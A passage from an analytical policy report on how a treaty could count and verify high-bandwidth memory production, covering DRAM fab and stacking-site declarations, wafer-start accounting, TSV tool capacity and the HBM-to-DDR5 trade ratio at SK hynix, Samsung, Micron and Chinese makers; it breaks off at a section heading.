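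In August 2026 SK hynix's board approved two more plants together, Y2 at Yongin and M17 at Cheongju, in response to demand for AI memory (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). Headlines about the approval can mislead, because the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had said in July that M17 would make NAND. M17 therefore doesn't belong in a count of DRAM wafers, whatever role it has in AI data centres.

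SK hynix is building a new cluster of fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. The company was trying to finish the first cleanroom there by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). Days later, it brought the timeline for the whole cluster forward by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). If a site list gave only the campus name, a single entry would soon cover a finished fab, half-built fabs and empty land.

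### Korean wafers and American stacks

SK hynix will ship wafers made in Korea to its plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, for packaging and testing, and sell the result to American customers as "Made in USA" HBM (Silicon Semiconductor's *SK hynix promises groundbreaking future for US-Korea AI*). It expects to open the plant's cleanroom by October 2028 and begin mass production in the second half of 2029. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce had expected mass production to begin a year sooner.

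SK hynix's Indiana plant will be its first HBM packaging site outside Korea, according to the ETNews article *SK하이닉스, 미국 1호 생산기지 첫 삽…현지 패키징으로 경쟁우위 확보* (이, 2026). So the company's existing HBM packaging plants must all be in Korea, but a declaration would still need to list the individual buildings.

The Indiana plant also shows how easily a stacking plant's capacity can end up in the wrong total. *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (권, 2026) reports a capacity of several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year. This is the number of wafers the plant can use, not the number it can make. Adding it to the capacity of the Korean fabs would count the same wafers twice and credit the United States with DRAM production that takes place in Korea.

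### The Chinese plants

China has at least two separate HBM efforts. CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, makes its own memory wafers. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that it was expanding HBM capacity quickly and had stockpiled tools to protect itself from export controls. They expected 8-high HBM2, a much older generation than HBM4, to enter mass production in the first half of 2025. They used the future tense even though that period had ended, so it is unclear whether production had begun. They also don't say where CXMT stacks and tests the memory.

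Huawei, the Chinese technology company, relies on two other firms for HBM. XMC, in Wuhan, makes the wafers, and SJSemi packages them. In August 2025 both were working at research scale and planned to expand in the following years. Both are on the US Entity List, which restricts their access to equipment with American content.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron each own both their DRAM fabs and their stacking plants, so each can follow a batch of wafers through its own records. In Huawei's chain, the wafers pass from one company to another. XMC knows how many wafers it shipped and SJSemi knows how many stacks came out, but neither necessarily has both figures. The agreement would therefore need reports from both companies, and Huawei's purchase records would be a useful third source.

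China also has a supply of stacks that no Chinese plant made. Patel and colleagues describe a trade in which suppliers abroad mount banned HBM in packages that can legally enter China, where buyers remove the stacks and reuse them. A workshop that removes stacks this way ships them without producing any memory. If inspectors found one, they should list its step as "recovery" and exclude its output from the production total.

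All this information about China is more than a year old, and plants described as research lines in 2025 may have grown a great deal since. A drafter should use it only as a list of companies to ask about, not as a baseline.

### The site list

The table gives the main step at each site. "Stacking and test" covers the final test of the stacks. The earlier wafer test could happen at the DRAM fab or in a separate building, so companies would have to add its location.

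| Site | Main step | TSV work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Icheon | DRAM wafers | Forming likely | Operating |
| SK hynix, Cheongju M15X | DRAM wafers | Forming likely | Operating, output rising |
| SK hynix, existing Korean packaging plants | Stacking and test | Exposing possible | Operating; buildings to be named |
| SK hynix, Cheongju P&T7 | Packaging, perhaps also of NAND | Exposing possible | Being built |
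| SK hynix, Yongin first fab | DRAM wafers expected | Forming likely | Being built |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y2 | DRAM wafers expected | Forming likely | Planned; board approved |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette | Stacking and test | Exposing possible | Being built |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | DRAM wafers | Forming likely | Operating |
| Samsung, Hwaseong | DRAM wafers | Forming likely | Operating; Line 12 to be confirmed |
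| Samsung, Cheonan | Packaging; HBM steps to be confirmed | Unknown | Operating |
| Samsung, Onyang new lines | Stacking and test | Exposing likely | First line being built |
| Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM and base-die wafers | Forming likely | Operating; new cleanroom being built |
| Micron, Taiwan | Stacking and test | Exposing possible | Operating; buildings to be named |
| Micron, Taoyuan Fab 11E | To be confirmed | Unknown | Construction reportedly halted |
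| Micron, Singapore | Stacking; test to be confirmed | Exposing possible | Being built; first tool installed |
| Micron, Idaho first fab | DRAM wafers | Forming likely if used for HBM | Being built |
| Micron, Idaho second fab | DRAM wafers | Forming likely if used for HBM | Planned for 2028 |
| CXMT | DRAM wafers; stacking site unknown | Forming likely | HBM status to be confirmed |
| XMC, Wuhan | HBM wafers | Forming likely | Research scale in August 2025 |
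| SJSemi | Packaging | Exposing possible | Research scale in August 2025 |

The TSV column is the weakest part of the table because it rests on inference. The vias are probably formed in the DRAM fab, because that step comes before the wiring, but they could be exposed elsewhere. Sean's description of Onyang puts thinning after the wafer leaves the DRAM fab, which suggests that Samsung exposes the vias at its packaging site. Micron's investor remarks and Silicon Semiconductor's report on Indiana don't give a location for either step, and Patel and colleagues list the tools but not the buildings they are in.

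The companies know which steps each building performs. The form can include two yes-or-no questions about each one: does it form TSVs, and does it expose them?

### One wafer in two fabs

Even a list with the right steps can lead to a wrong total, because some DRAM wafers pass through more than one fab. For example, Li and Chen (2026), in *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND, converts Hwaseong Line 12 to 1c DRAM*, relayed a February report from the Korean outlet The Elec that Samsung would stop making NAND on the line as early as March and then turn it into an "end fab" for 1c DRAM, the generation of memory that Samsung uses in HBM4. The end fab would add the metal wiring and carry out the last front-end steps on wafers started on other lines.

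Suppose a starting fab puts 50,000 blank wafers a month into production and sends them all to Line 12. If each fab declares the wafers it processes, the total is 100,000, twice the real figure. The wafers could just as easily go uncounted. The starting fab's manager could defend leaving them out because that fab doesn't finish them, and Line 12's manager could do the same because Line 12 doesn't start them. The total would then be zero.

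The simplest rule is to count a wafer as production only at the site where it enters as a blank disc. Every later site still reports the wafer, but as received and sent on. Wafer starts match how the industry measures capacity, and the starting point stays the same if a company later moves the wiring elsewhere. Counting wafers when they leave the end fab would lack these advantages, though it would exclude wafers that broke on the way. A wafer started in a country outside the agreement would never appear as a start, but inspectors would find it among the wafers received at the next site.

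Line 12 raises a further problem for HBM. Wafers move there between the memory-cell and wiring steps, which is also when HBM makers form the TSVs. Samsung could form them before the wafers leave the starting fab or after they reach Line 12. If it forms them at Line 12, the starting fab would truthfully report wafers without TSVs, and Line 12 would report HBM wafers that it never started. The table guesses that TSV forming happens in "the DRAM fab", but that doesn't identify which of the two fabs does it.

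Capacity figures for the two fabs can't be added either. Line 12 could process about 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month as a NAND line, but its capacity as an end fab may be quite different, and it would only finish wafers started elsewhere. It can still increase Samsung's output. It is reportedly meant to ease bottlenecks in 1c production, and if wiring limits the starting fabs, they can start more wafers once Line 12 takes over some of that work. An agreement that set a baseline for each fab would need to revise the starting fabs' baselines when an end fab opened, even if they had installed no new tools.

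One entry per building, or per line where a building holds several, makes more sense than one per campus. A campus entry would avoid some double counting, because wafers that stayed within Hwaseong would be counted only once. But Samsung is also expanding 1c production at Pyeongtaek, and wafers sent from there to Line 12 would still be counted twice. A campus total would also hide the bottleneck that an inspector most needs to see when judging how fast production could grow.

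### What a site entry should contain

Each entry needs four main fields:

- **Step:** the numbered manufacturing steps that the site performs, with separate answers for forming and exposing TSVs.
- **Inputs received:** the number and type of objects that arrived during the period, and the site that sent each batch. For a starting fab, these are blank wafers.
- **Outputs sent:** the number and type of objects that left, in the state in which they left.
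- **Next site:** the building that received each batch, even if it belongs to another company or is in another country.

The owner, the address, the site's status and the date of that status can go at the top. The entries for Line 12 and its neighbours might look like the example below, which uses invented figures and assumes no breakage and no wafers left in process. It also assumes that the starting fab forms the TSVs and the stacking plant exposes them.

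| Field | Starting fab | Line 12 | Stacking plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 and 2: memory cells and TSV formation | 3 and 4: wiring and wafer test | 5 to 12: front bumps to final test and cutting |
| Inputs received | 50,000 blank wafers | 50,000 unwired wafers | 30,000 HBM wafers, plus base wafers from a foundry |
| Outputs sent | 50,000 unwired wafers | 30,000 HBM wafers and 20,000 ordinary DRAM wafers | Finished stacks, by type |
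| Next site | Line 12 | Stacking plant for the HBM wafers; other packaging plants for the rest | Plants that mount stacks beside processors |

Only the 50,000 blank wafers count as wafer starts. Line 12's outputs show that 30,000 of them went into HBM, a figure missing from the starting fab's entry. The 30,000 should include the wafers for top dies, which go to the same stacking plant.

The same fields work for Micron. Hiroshima's entry would list a stacking plant in Taiwan as the next site for one batch and one in Singapore for another, and each stacking plant's entry would list Hiroshima as the sender. For these batches, Japan would declare only the wafer starts, and Taiwan or Singapore would declare only the finished stacks.

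Companies may object to the last field because it reveals their customers. It reveals little that is commercially secret when wafers move between a company's own plants. For finished stacks, the public version could name only the country of the next site, while the inspectors' version identifies the building.

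## Declaring wafers at the DRAM fab, and how easily they switch to other memory

If a wafer counts as production where it enters as a blank disc, the DRAM fab files the first declaration in the chain. Its managers can easily report how many wafers they started in a month. It is harder to establish how many were for HBM, and harder still to judge how many of the rest could have been.

### What a fab can count

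A fab can report its DRAM wafer starts as one total, or split them by process generation or by product. DRAM makers call their successive process generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller memory cells than the last. Micron calls its latest ones 1-beta and 1-gamma. The table shows one fab's monthly return at each level of detail, using invented figures for a company that makes HBM only on 1b.

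| Level of detail | Wafer starts in the month | What an inspector can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 120,000 | The most DRAM the fab could produce |
| Process generation | 70,000 on 1b and 50,000 on 1c | At most 70,000 wafers were for HBM |
| Product | 33,000 for HBM dies with TSVs, 3,000 for HBM top dies and 84,000 for other DRAM | 36,000 wafers were for HBM |

The total number of wafers started is the easiest figure to check, but it can stay flat while HBM production changes a great deal. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reported that Micron planned to add capacity for up to 60,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, after making 40,000 to 50,000 a month in 2025. Micron's first new Idaho fab won't produce wafers until mid-2027, so most of the extra HBM wafers presumably replace wafers for other memory. Micron could more than double its HBM production this way while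 hardly changing its total wafer starts.

Splitting the total by process generation helps when a company makes HBM on only some of its processes. According to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026), Micron still uses 1-beta for HBM4. In December 2025 Micron expected 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026, so an inspector could rule out a large part of its output as HBM4. Ruling out 1-gamma output will soon stop working, because Micron plans to start HBM4E on that process in 2027. TrendForce (2026) reported that SK hynix is also likely to move from 1b for HBM4 to 1c for HBM4E. Samsung already uses 1c for HBM4. A treaty that treated 1c as "non-HBM" would be wrong from the start, and treating 1-gamma that way would be out of date by the end of 2027.

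One process generation can also be used for very different products. The analysis firm TechInsights identified SK hynix's 1z process both in the HBM3 beside an Nvidia processor (TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*) and in the memory of an iPhone 15 Pro (TechInsights' *SK hynix H58G66AK6H-X132 1z nm 16 Gb LPDDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*). Only a count by product separates the two, and to get that count an inspector has to rely on the company's records or examine the wafers.

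### When a wafer becomes HBM

Fabs print circuits by shining light through patterned plates called masks, with a separate mask for each layer of the design. Each HBM core die design and each DDR5 die design has its own mask set. The first mask fixes the size and position of the dies, so an HBM wafer can't become DDR5 after that step. At that point the fab has barely begun building the memory cells, and the wafer is still many steps from the TSV tools.

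The wafer still looks like ordinary DRAM to a visitor, but someone who can measure the pattern will see that the dies are larger. SK hynix's 16-gigabit HBM3 die is about 100 square millimetres, calculated from the density that Patel and colleagues give. A 16-gigabit DDR5 die from the same company measures 52.61 square millimetres, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*. The inspector also needs to know the die's capacity, because a 32-gigabit die at that DDR5 density would measure about 105 square millimetres, nearly the same as the HBM3 die.

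The layout also has areas without memory cells, where the TSVs will go. These areas are good evidence of HBM if the design has more than 3,000 TSVs per die, the threshold in the American definition.

Wafers for top dies are harder to identify as HBM because they have no TSVs. The maker presumably prints them with the same circuit masks as the other core dies and skips the TSV steps. If so, an inspector could still identify them by their mask set. Inspectors should ask each company whether it makes them this way.

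### Fields for the fab's return

The general site entry already covers what arrives, what leaves and where it goes next. A DRAM fab should fill in some further fields every month, because its product mix can change within a quarter.

| Field | What the fab enters |
|---|---|
| Total starts | Blank wafers that entered DRAM production |
| Starts by process generation | One figure for each generation, with the HBM products the company makes on it |
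| Starts by product | HBM wafers with TSVs, HBM top-die wafers and other DRAM |
| Base-die wafers | Starts, kept out of the DRAM total |
| Mask sets | An identifying number for each HBM product, with its die area and capacity |
| Wafers in process | The number at the start and end of the month, by product |
| Wafers scrapped | The number, by product and manufacturing step |
| Finished wafers | The number sent on or put into storage, by product |
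| Good dies | The number that passed the wafer test, by product |

For each product, the wafer figures should satisfy a simple equation:

wafers in process at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in process at the end

Suppose the fab in the example had 200,000 HBM wafers in process at the start of the month. It started 36,000 more, finished 34,000 and scrapped 1,000, so it should have 201,000 in process at the end. If it has only 196,000, an inspector should look for the other 5,000. The company can't explain the gap by saying it turned those wafers into DDR5.

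The fab should report actual starts and label any forecast as a forecast. Managers can change next month's plan for ordinary business reasons, and they shouldn't have to explain each change as if it were a false declaration.

### What can switch, and how fast

People in the industry often describe DRAM capacity as "fungible", meaning that a company can use it for different kinds of memory. The term may refer to a wafer already in the fab, the next wafers on the same line, or the tools in the building, and these differ in how easily they can switch.

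| What might switch | What has to change | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wafer already started | Nothing can change it after the first mask | Never | The pattern on the wafer |
| A line's next wafers | The masks and some process steps | Almost at once for starts; about 5 months to packaged DDR5 and over 6 to packaged HBM | A finished design for that process; for HBM, also TSV tools, stacking capacity and customer approval |
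| A building's tool set | TSV and bumping tools, or a whole new cleanroom | Roughly a year for Micron's 2026 expansion; about four years for its first New York fab | Tool deliveries and cleanroom space |

In a reply to the forum user Xebec's thread *How "fungible" are memory maker fabs for switching between memory types?*, an anonymous practitioner assumed five months from wafer start to packaged chip. According to TweakTown, TrendForce's Avril Wu said in 2024 that HBM took more than six months to produce, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5. The forum figure is a rule of thumb, but it is consistent with Wu's.

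Because of these long production times, a halt to HBM production can't take effect immediately. If a fab started its last HBM wafers on 1 January, they could still become stacks in July. The company could scrap them or hold them part-finished, but it couldn't use them for phones or laptops. An agreement that can order a halt, like the draft treaty described earlier, therefore needs a rule for wafers in process. The rule could let the fab finish them under inspection and count the stacks, or require the fab to scrap them at a stated step.

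Switching the next wafers is much easier. Another participant in Xebec's thread, who had run fabs, wrote that all types of DRAM use the same basic process, with TSVs added for HBM, and that changing product causes no downtime beyond swapping masks. A third wrote that each product needs its own test and packaging equipment and programs, so the company as a whole can't change so quickly. Both can be right, because testing and packaging come after the fab's work.

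Switching from HBM to other memory is also easier than switching to HBM. A company that switches to DDR5 needs DDR5 masks and enough ordinary test and packaging capacity for the extra dies, since nearly twice as many fit on each wafer. Its TSV tools then stand idle. A company switching to HBM needs capacity on TSV tools, which Patel and colleagues call the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity. It also needs stacking capacity, and the forum's participants agreed that ordinary packaging lines don't help with stacking. One recalled an analysis from over a year earlier in which the fab was not the limit at any of the three big makers. At one of them, the limit was the material and tools for bonding with film, which he guessed made up about 0.1 percent of production cost.

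A new HBM product also needs the customer's approval, which TrendForce estimated in 2023 took two quarters (I-Connect007, *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24*). A company that moves more wafers to a design its customer already buys should need less time. Mark Webb, a memory consultant, goes further than the forum's participants. He argues in *Five Fun HBM Facts* that both the designs and the capacity are specific to HBM, so supply can only grow fairly steadily. He is probably right about switching capacity to HBM, but his argument is weaker for switching it back to other memory.

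For an agreement meant to guard against breakout, the physical limits matter more than the commercial ones. A government in a hurry could tell its companies to skip customer approval and ignore their contracts for phone memory, but it couldn't do much to shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab, or supply TSV tools that nobody had ordered. The three big makers already have HBM mask sets, so masks would hardly delay them.

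Changing a building's tools is the slowest kind of switch and the easiest to see from outside. Micron's 2026 expansion was fast because it already had fabs to put the tools in. Micron raised its planned spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to about $20 billion, mainly for HBM and its 1-gamma process, and brought forward equipment orders, but warned that cleanrooms were taking longer to build. It planned to break ground on its first New York fab in early 2026 and expected supply from it in 2030 and beyond.

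### The trade ratio

When a fab moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM, it produces much less memory. The industry measures the difference with the trade ratio, which is the wafer capacity needed for a bit of HBM divided by the capacity needed for a bit of DDR5. In December 2025 Micron told investors that the ratio was 3 to 1 and that it would increase with future generations of HBM.

Suppose a fab starts 100,000 DDR5 wafers a month and moves 30,000 of them to HBM. At a ratio of 3 to 1, those 30,000 wafers carry as many usable bits as 10,000 DDR5 wafers. The fab still starts 100,000 wafers, but its output in bits falls by a fifth. If a company's memory sales in bits fell like this and its wafer starts did not, analysts would have reason to ask whether it had moved capacity to HBM.

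The ratio has two main causes, which multiply:

trade ratio = (DDR5 bits per square millimetre ÷ HBM bits per square millimetre) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield)

HBM has fewer bits per square millimetre because the TSVs take up space on the die. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix dies, a DDR4 die made on 1z with 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and an HBM3 die with 0.16. TechInsights' analysis puts the HBM3 die on 1z as well, so a difference in process generation doesn't distort the comparison. The first factor is then 0.296 ÷ 0.16, or 1.85. The DDR4 die is a reasonable stand-in for DDR5, since the DDR5 die TechInsights measured has almost the same density, 0.304.

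Lower yield has to account for the rest. If 90 percent of DDR5 dies end up as working products, a ratio of 3 implies that only about 56 percent of HBM dies do. The 90 percent is an assumption, but the result agrees with TrendForce's May 2024 estimate of HBM yields, around 50 to 60 percent, reported by TechPowerUp (2024). Patel and colleagues think that more of the loss occurs in the DRAM fab than in stacking, partly because TSVs have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack. Stacking losses also add up, since one bad joint can ruin a whole stack of good dies.

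Other estimates give a lower ratio. TweakTown reported one in which HBM dies are 35 to 45 percent larger than DDR5 dies of the same capacity and yields are 20 to 30 percent lower. If that yield gap is relative rather than in percentage points, the ratio is only about 1.7 to 2.1. These figures are from 2024, before HBM4, and came from the same research firm as the estimate in TechPowerUp. A drafter should therefore be wary of building any single ratio into a treaty.

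The newest estimates are that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, or more. On 20 May 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, said that the ratio is above three and rising from one generation to the next (Otto (2026), in *Micron*). In August Micron gave a figure of roughly three at Hot Chips, according to TrendForce (2026). In November TrendForce told an audience in Seoul that HBM needs three to four times the wafers (Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Micron benefits when investors and customers believe that memory is scarce, so TrendForce's separate estimate is useful support.

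The ratio will probably rise further, because HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E and taller stacks have more joints that can fail. But it might not rise every year. TrendForce expects 8-high HBM4 stacks to overtake 12-high ones in the second half of 2027, according to Sean, and shorter stacks should lose fewer dies in bonding.

If each fab reports its wafer starts and good dies by product, and each stacking plant reports its losses, inspectors can calculate the ratio and see when it changes, so the declaration doesn't need to specify it.

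The ratio also helps explain why companies switch. Not counting the extra cost of stacking, a wafer of HBM earns as much as a wafer of DDR5 only if a bit of HBM sells for about three times as much. TrendForce (*Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, 2025) reported that the price of HBM3E had been four to five times that of server DDR5, and expected the multiple to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. On those figures, DDR5 became the more profitable use of a wafer. HBM could become more profitable again, since TrendForce now expects its average price to more than double in 2027.

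### What Samsung and SK hynix reportedly did

The first detailed report of a switch concerned Samsung. Chee (2025), in *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM*, relayed a report by the Korean outlet DealSite that Samsung was considering moving 30 to 40 percent of its HBM3 and HBM3E capacity, up to 80,000 wafers a month, to ordinary memory. Samsung reportedly expected an operating margin of over 60 percent on DDR5 and similar memory, against about 30 percent on HBM3E. Han and Kuo, in *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits*, described the change as already under way and also put it at about 80,000 wafers.

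The percentage and the wafer count are hard to reconcile. If 80,000 wafers were 30 to 40 percent of the capacity, total capacity would be 200,000 to 267,000 wafers a month. Almost a year later, TrendForce put all of Samsung's TSV capacity at 180,000, or perhaps 196,000 with top-die wafers added. The two figures are consistent only if the share was about 40 percent and Samsung's capacity in 2025 was already nearly as high as TrendForce's later figure. Chee's account relies on DealSite's source and includes no confirmation of the plan from Samsung. The report quotes a Samsung executive, but only on competing with SK hynix for profit.

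According to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026), the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported in June 2026 that SK hynix was slowing the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 and giving more attention to ordinary DRAM. Mujtaba, in *After Earning Major Profits From HBM, SK Hynix Now Plans To Prioritize*, quotes the same article, which cites unnamed industry sources. Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, also attributes the news to reports in South Korea, so all this coverage may be a single piece of evidence.

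It is also weaker evidence of a switch than the headlines suggest, because a line that stays on HBM3E is still making HBM. SK hynix uses 1b DRAM for both HBM3E and HBM4, according to TrendForce, so a declaration by process generation would not distinguish them, and neither would a single total for "HBM". Inspectors would need separate figures for each HBM generation, and would have to look for a rise in DDR5 wafer starts on the same process.

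TrendForce cut its forecast of SK hynix's 2026 HBM4 shipments from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion, but it linked the cut to a later start of mass production. It had already reported an expected reduction of 20 to 30 percent from SK hynix's original target, which it attributed to delays to Rubin, Nvidia's new accelerator. A shortfall in HBM4 could therefore have come from the Rubin delays, without any decision to favour DDR5.

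SK hynix has confirmed much less. Digital Today reported that the company responded to an earlier report of delays on an earnings call, saying that HBM4 was on the schedule agreed with customers and that it was producing the volumes they had asked for. That response doesn't show whether the company later postponed any conversions.

The July reports help explain how both could be true. Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly giving additional or flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other ordinary memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised to customers (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). This fits how companies sell HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains that the three big suppliers set HBM prices annually, and Micron confirmed in December 2025 that it had agreed price and volume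 for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Suppliers can shift only the capacity beyond such contracts as the market changes from month to month.

Other sources reported capacity moving the opposite way in the same year. In March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) reported that suppliers were shifting capacity towards HBM and server memory. On 1 July, the trade association SEMI told four US cabinet secretaries that memory makers were moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM (*Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions*, 2026). Different companies may have been doing different things, and a company can add HBM lines in one fab while it postpones them in another. Outsiders can't tell from press reports what happened, but monthly wafer starts by product would have shown it.

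### Why count here

The best reason to count at the DRAM fab is that nobody can make HBM without one. Three companies own nearly all the relevant fabs, and each fab is a huge building with a distinctive supply of tools, gases and electricity. Someone might hide some stacking in a small workshop, but they would still need DRAM wafers.

A fab count also gives the earliest warning. An HBM wafer takes more than six months to become a packaged stack, so a sudden rise in HBM wafer starts in January would show in the February return. The other members of the agreement would then have several months to ask questions before the extra stacks existed, which a count of finished stacks would not allow.

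Finally, wafer starts limit HBM output. No matter how a company divides its dies between 8-high and 12-high stacks, it can't use more dies than its wafers carried, plus any it had in stock or bought. Working out how many stacks a given number of wafers can yield takes a longer calculation, but even a rough limit would expose a country that declared few HBM wafers and shipped many stacks.

### Why not to rely on it

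The ceiling is loose because most DRAM wafers are used for other memory. Webb puts HBM at 11 percent of DRAM bits. With a trade ratio of 3, that is about 27 percent of wafers, so a ceiling based on total wafer starts would be nearly four times actual HBM production. An inspector could miss a large increase in HBM production that stayed below the ceiling.

This objection will weaken as HBM's share of DRAM output grows. Webb expects HBM to reach about 20 percent of bits over four years. That would be 43 percent of wafers at a ratio of 3 and half at a ratio of 4. The share also depends on which wafers are counted. In 2024 TrendForce expected HBM to take about 14 percent of all DRAM capacity by the end of the year, but 35 percent of wafers on advanced processes. A ceiling for each process generation would therefore be tighter than one for the whole fab.

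Wafer starts reported by product avoid the problem, but they are the figures companies most want to keep secret. A rival who knew how many HBM4 wafers SK hynix started and how many dies passed the test could work out its yield and estimate its costs. Customers could use the same figures in price negotiations. Digital Today reports that makers and their customers now keep secret key information about HBM4 that was public for earlier generations. A sensible arrangement would give the product figures only to inspectors and publish a combined total some months later. With so few companies, even a national total can reveal a single company's figure, as Japan's would reveal Micron's.

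Product mix is also easy to change. A fab could accurately declare no HBM wafer starts in March and then start thousands in April, provided it had the masks and access to TSV tools. The March declaration would therefore be a poor guide to how much HBM the country could make by the end of the year. To estimate that, an inspector also needs to know how many wafers a month the TSV tools can process.

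## Declaring capacity at the through-silicon-via lines

The TSV tools set this limit because, as Patel and colleagues explain, a company converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM mainly has to add tools to form and expose the vias. It also needs more bumping tools, because all HBM wafers except those for top dies get bumps on both sides. Suppose a fab starts 120,000 DRAM wafers a month but can put vias in only 40,000. It can make at most 40,000 wafers of HBM dies with vias a month, no matter how many HBM masks it owns.

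Analysts quote HBM capacity in TSV wafers per month. In 2024, TrendForce used each company's TSV capacity to estimate HBM's share of advanced DRAM wafers, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge*. That method works only if companies use nearly all their capacity. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) lists HBM output and TSV processing capacity separately, and a declaration should do the same.

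### The tools and what they prove

Patel and colleagues list the equipment that a conversion requires. None of it is unique to HBM, so its value as evidence depends on which building an inspector finds it in.

| Tool | Job on the TSV line | Other uses | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via etchers | Cut deep holes in the silicon | Interposers, sensors | Strong in a DRAM fab |
| Deposition tools | Line the holes and prepare surfaces for plating | Nearly every chip | Weak |
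| Copper plating tools | Fill the holes and build the bumps | Chip wiring, bumps on processors | Moderate; better if set up to fill vias |
| Carrier bonders and debonders | Attach wafers to carriers and remove them | Interposers, image sensors, power chips | Strong in a memory packaging plant |
| Grinders | Thin the wafer | Nearly all packaged memory | Weak |
| Etchers for the back of the wafer | Expose the copper | Other chips with TSVs | Moderate |
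| Bumping tools | Pattern the bumps and strip the leftover material | Processors and many other chips | Weak, unless wafers pass through twice |
| Optical inspection tools | Check the bumps for defects | Any chip with bumps | Weak |

Via etchers in a DRAM fab are good evidence of high-bandwidth memory production because making ordinary DRAM doesn't require them. The fab's many other etchers make features at most a few microns deep, while a via has to be as deep as the finished die is thick, which is between 20 and 50 microns. In a packaging plant, carrier bonders are the better sign, since ordinary memory wafers go onto tape after grinding and don't need a carrier.

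The tools also determine the line's capacity, which is the capacity of its slowest group:

capacity of a tool group = tools × wafers per hour × hours in the month × share of time the tools are available ÷ passes per wafer

For example, suppose a line has 12 via etchers that each process 6 wafers an hour, and 8 carrier bonders that each process 7. With 720 hours in the month and tools available 85 percent of the time, the etchers can handle about 44,000 wafers and the bonders about 34,000. If every other group of tools can handle more, the line's capacity is 34,000. Adding two bonders would raise it by a quarter, to about 43,000. An inspector who watched only the etchers, the most distinctive tools, would miss the expansion.

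### What each company can process

SK hynix had the largest TSV capacity in October 2025, at 150,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025). Two months later, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cited ETNews figures of 160,000 to 170,000 for SK hynix and 170,000 for Samsung. Samsung reportedly planned to reach about 250,000 by the end of 2026, partly by converting existing lines.

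The newest estimates are less precise. In September 2026, TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) gave a range of 150,000 to 200,000 for each of the two Korean companies. The 50,000 difference between the low and high estimates is as large as Micron's entire HBM output in 2025.

권's September report puts Micron at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, with up to 60,000 more in 2026. An industry source expected a total of about 100,000 by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure is described as capacity in TrendForce's English summary but as output in the Korean original. If Micron had idle tools in 2025, its capacity was already higher than 50,000.

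It is also unclear which step the 60,000 refers to. 권 names Taiwan and Singapore as Micron's HBM production sites, but Micron stacks HBM there using wafers from Hiroshima. The figure might therefore measure how many wafers Micron can stack, not how many it can put vias in. In either case, Singapore can't account for much of the increase by December, because its new packaging plant received its first tool only on 19 November.

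CXMT's capacity figures are mostly plans. In August 2024, Fan reported in *CXMT's initial HBM capacity in Hefei reaches one-third of Korean manufacturers* that the company was setting up a line for 50,000 wafers a month. A year later, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Wccftech relayed a report by the Korean outlet MK that CXMT would devote 20 percent of its production to HBM3, or about 60,000 wafers a month.

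| Company | Wafers a month | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 150,000 | TSV capacity | TrendForce, October 2025 |
| SK hynix | 150,000 to 200,000 | HBM capacity | TrendForce, September 2026 |
| Samsung | 170,000 | HBM capacity | TrendForce, December 2025 |
| Samsung | 150,000 to 200,000 | HBM capacity | TrendForce, September 2026 |
| Samsung | About 150,000 | DRAM wafers processed for HBM | TrendForce, September 2026 |
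| Micron | 40,000 to 50,000 | HBM output in 2025 | 권, September 2026 |
| Micron | About 100,000 | HBM capacity expected by the end of 2026 | 권, September 2026 |
| CXMT | About 60,000 | Planned HBM3 production | Wccftech, February 2026 |

Only one row uses the term "TSV capacity". The others probably refer to the same thing, but a drafter who used them as baselines would need each company to confirm it.

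### Capacity is not output

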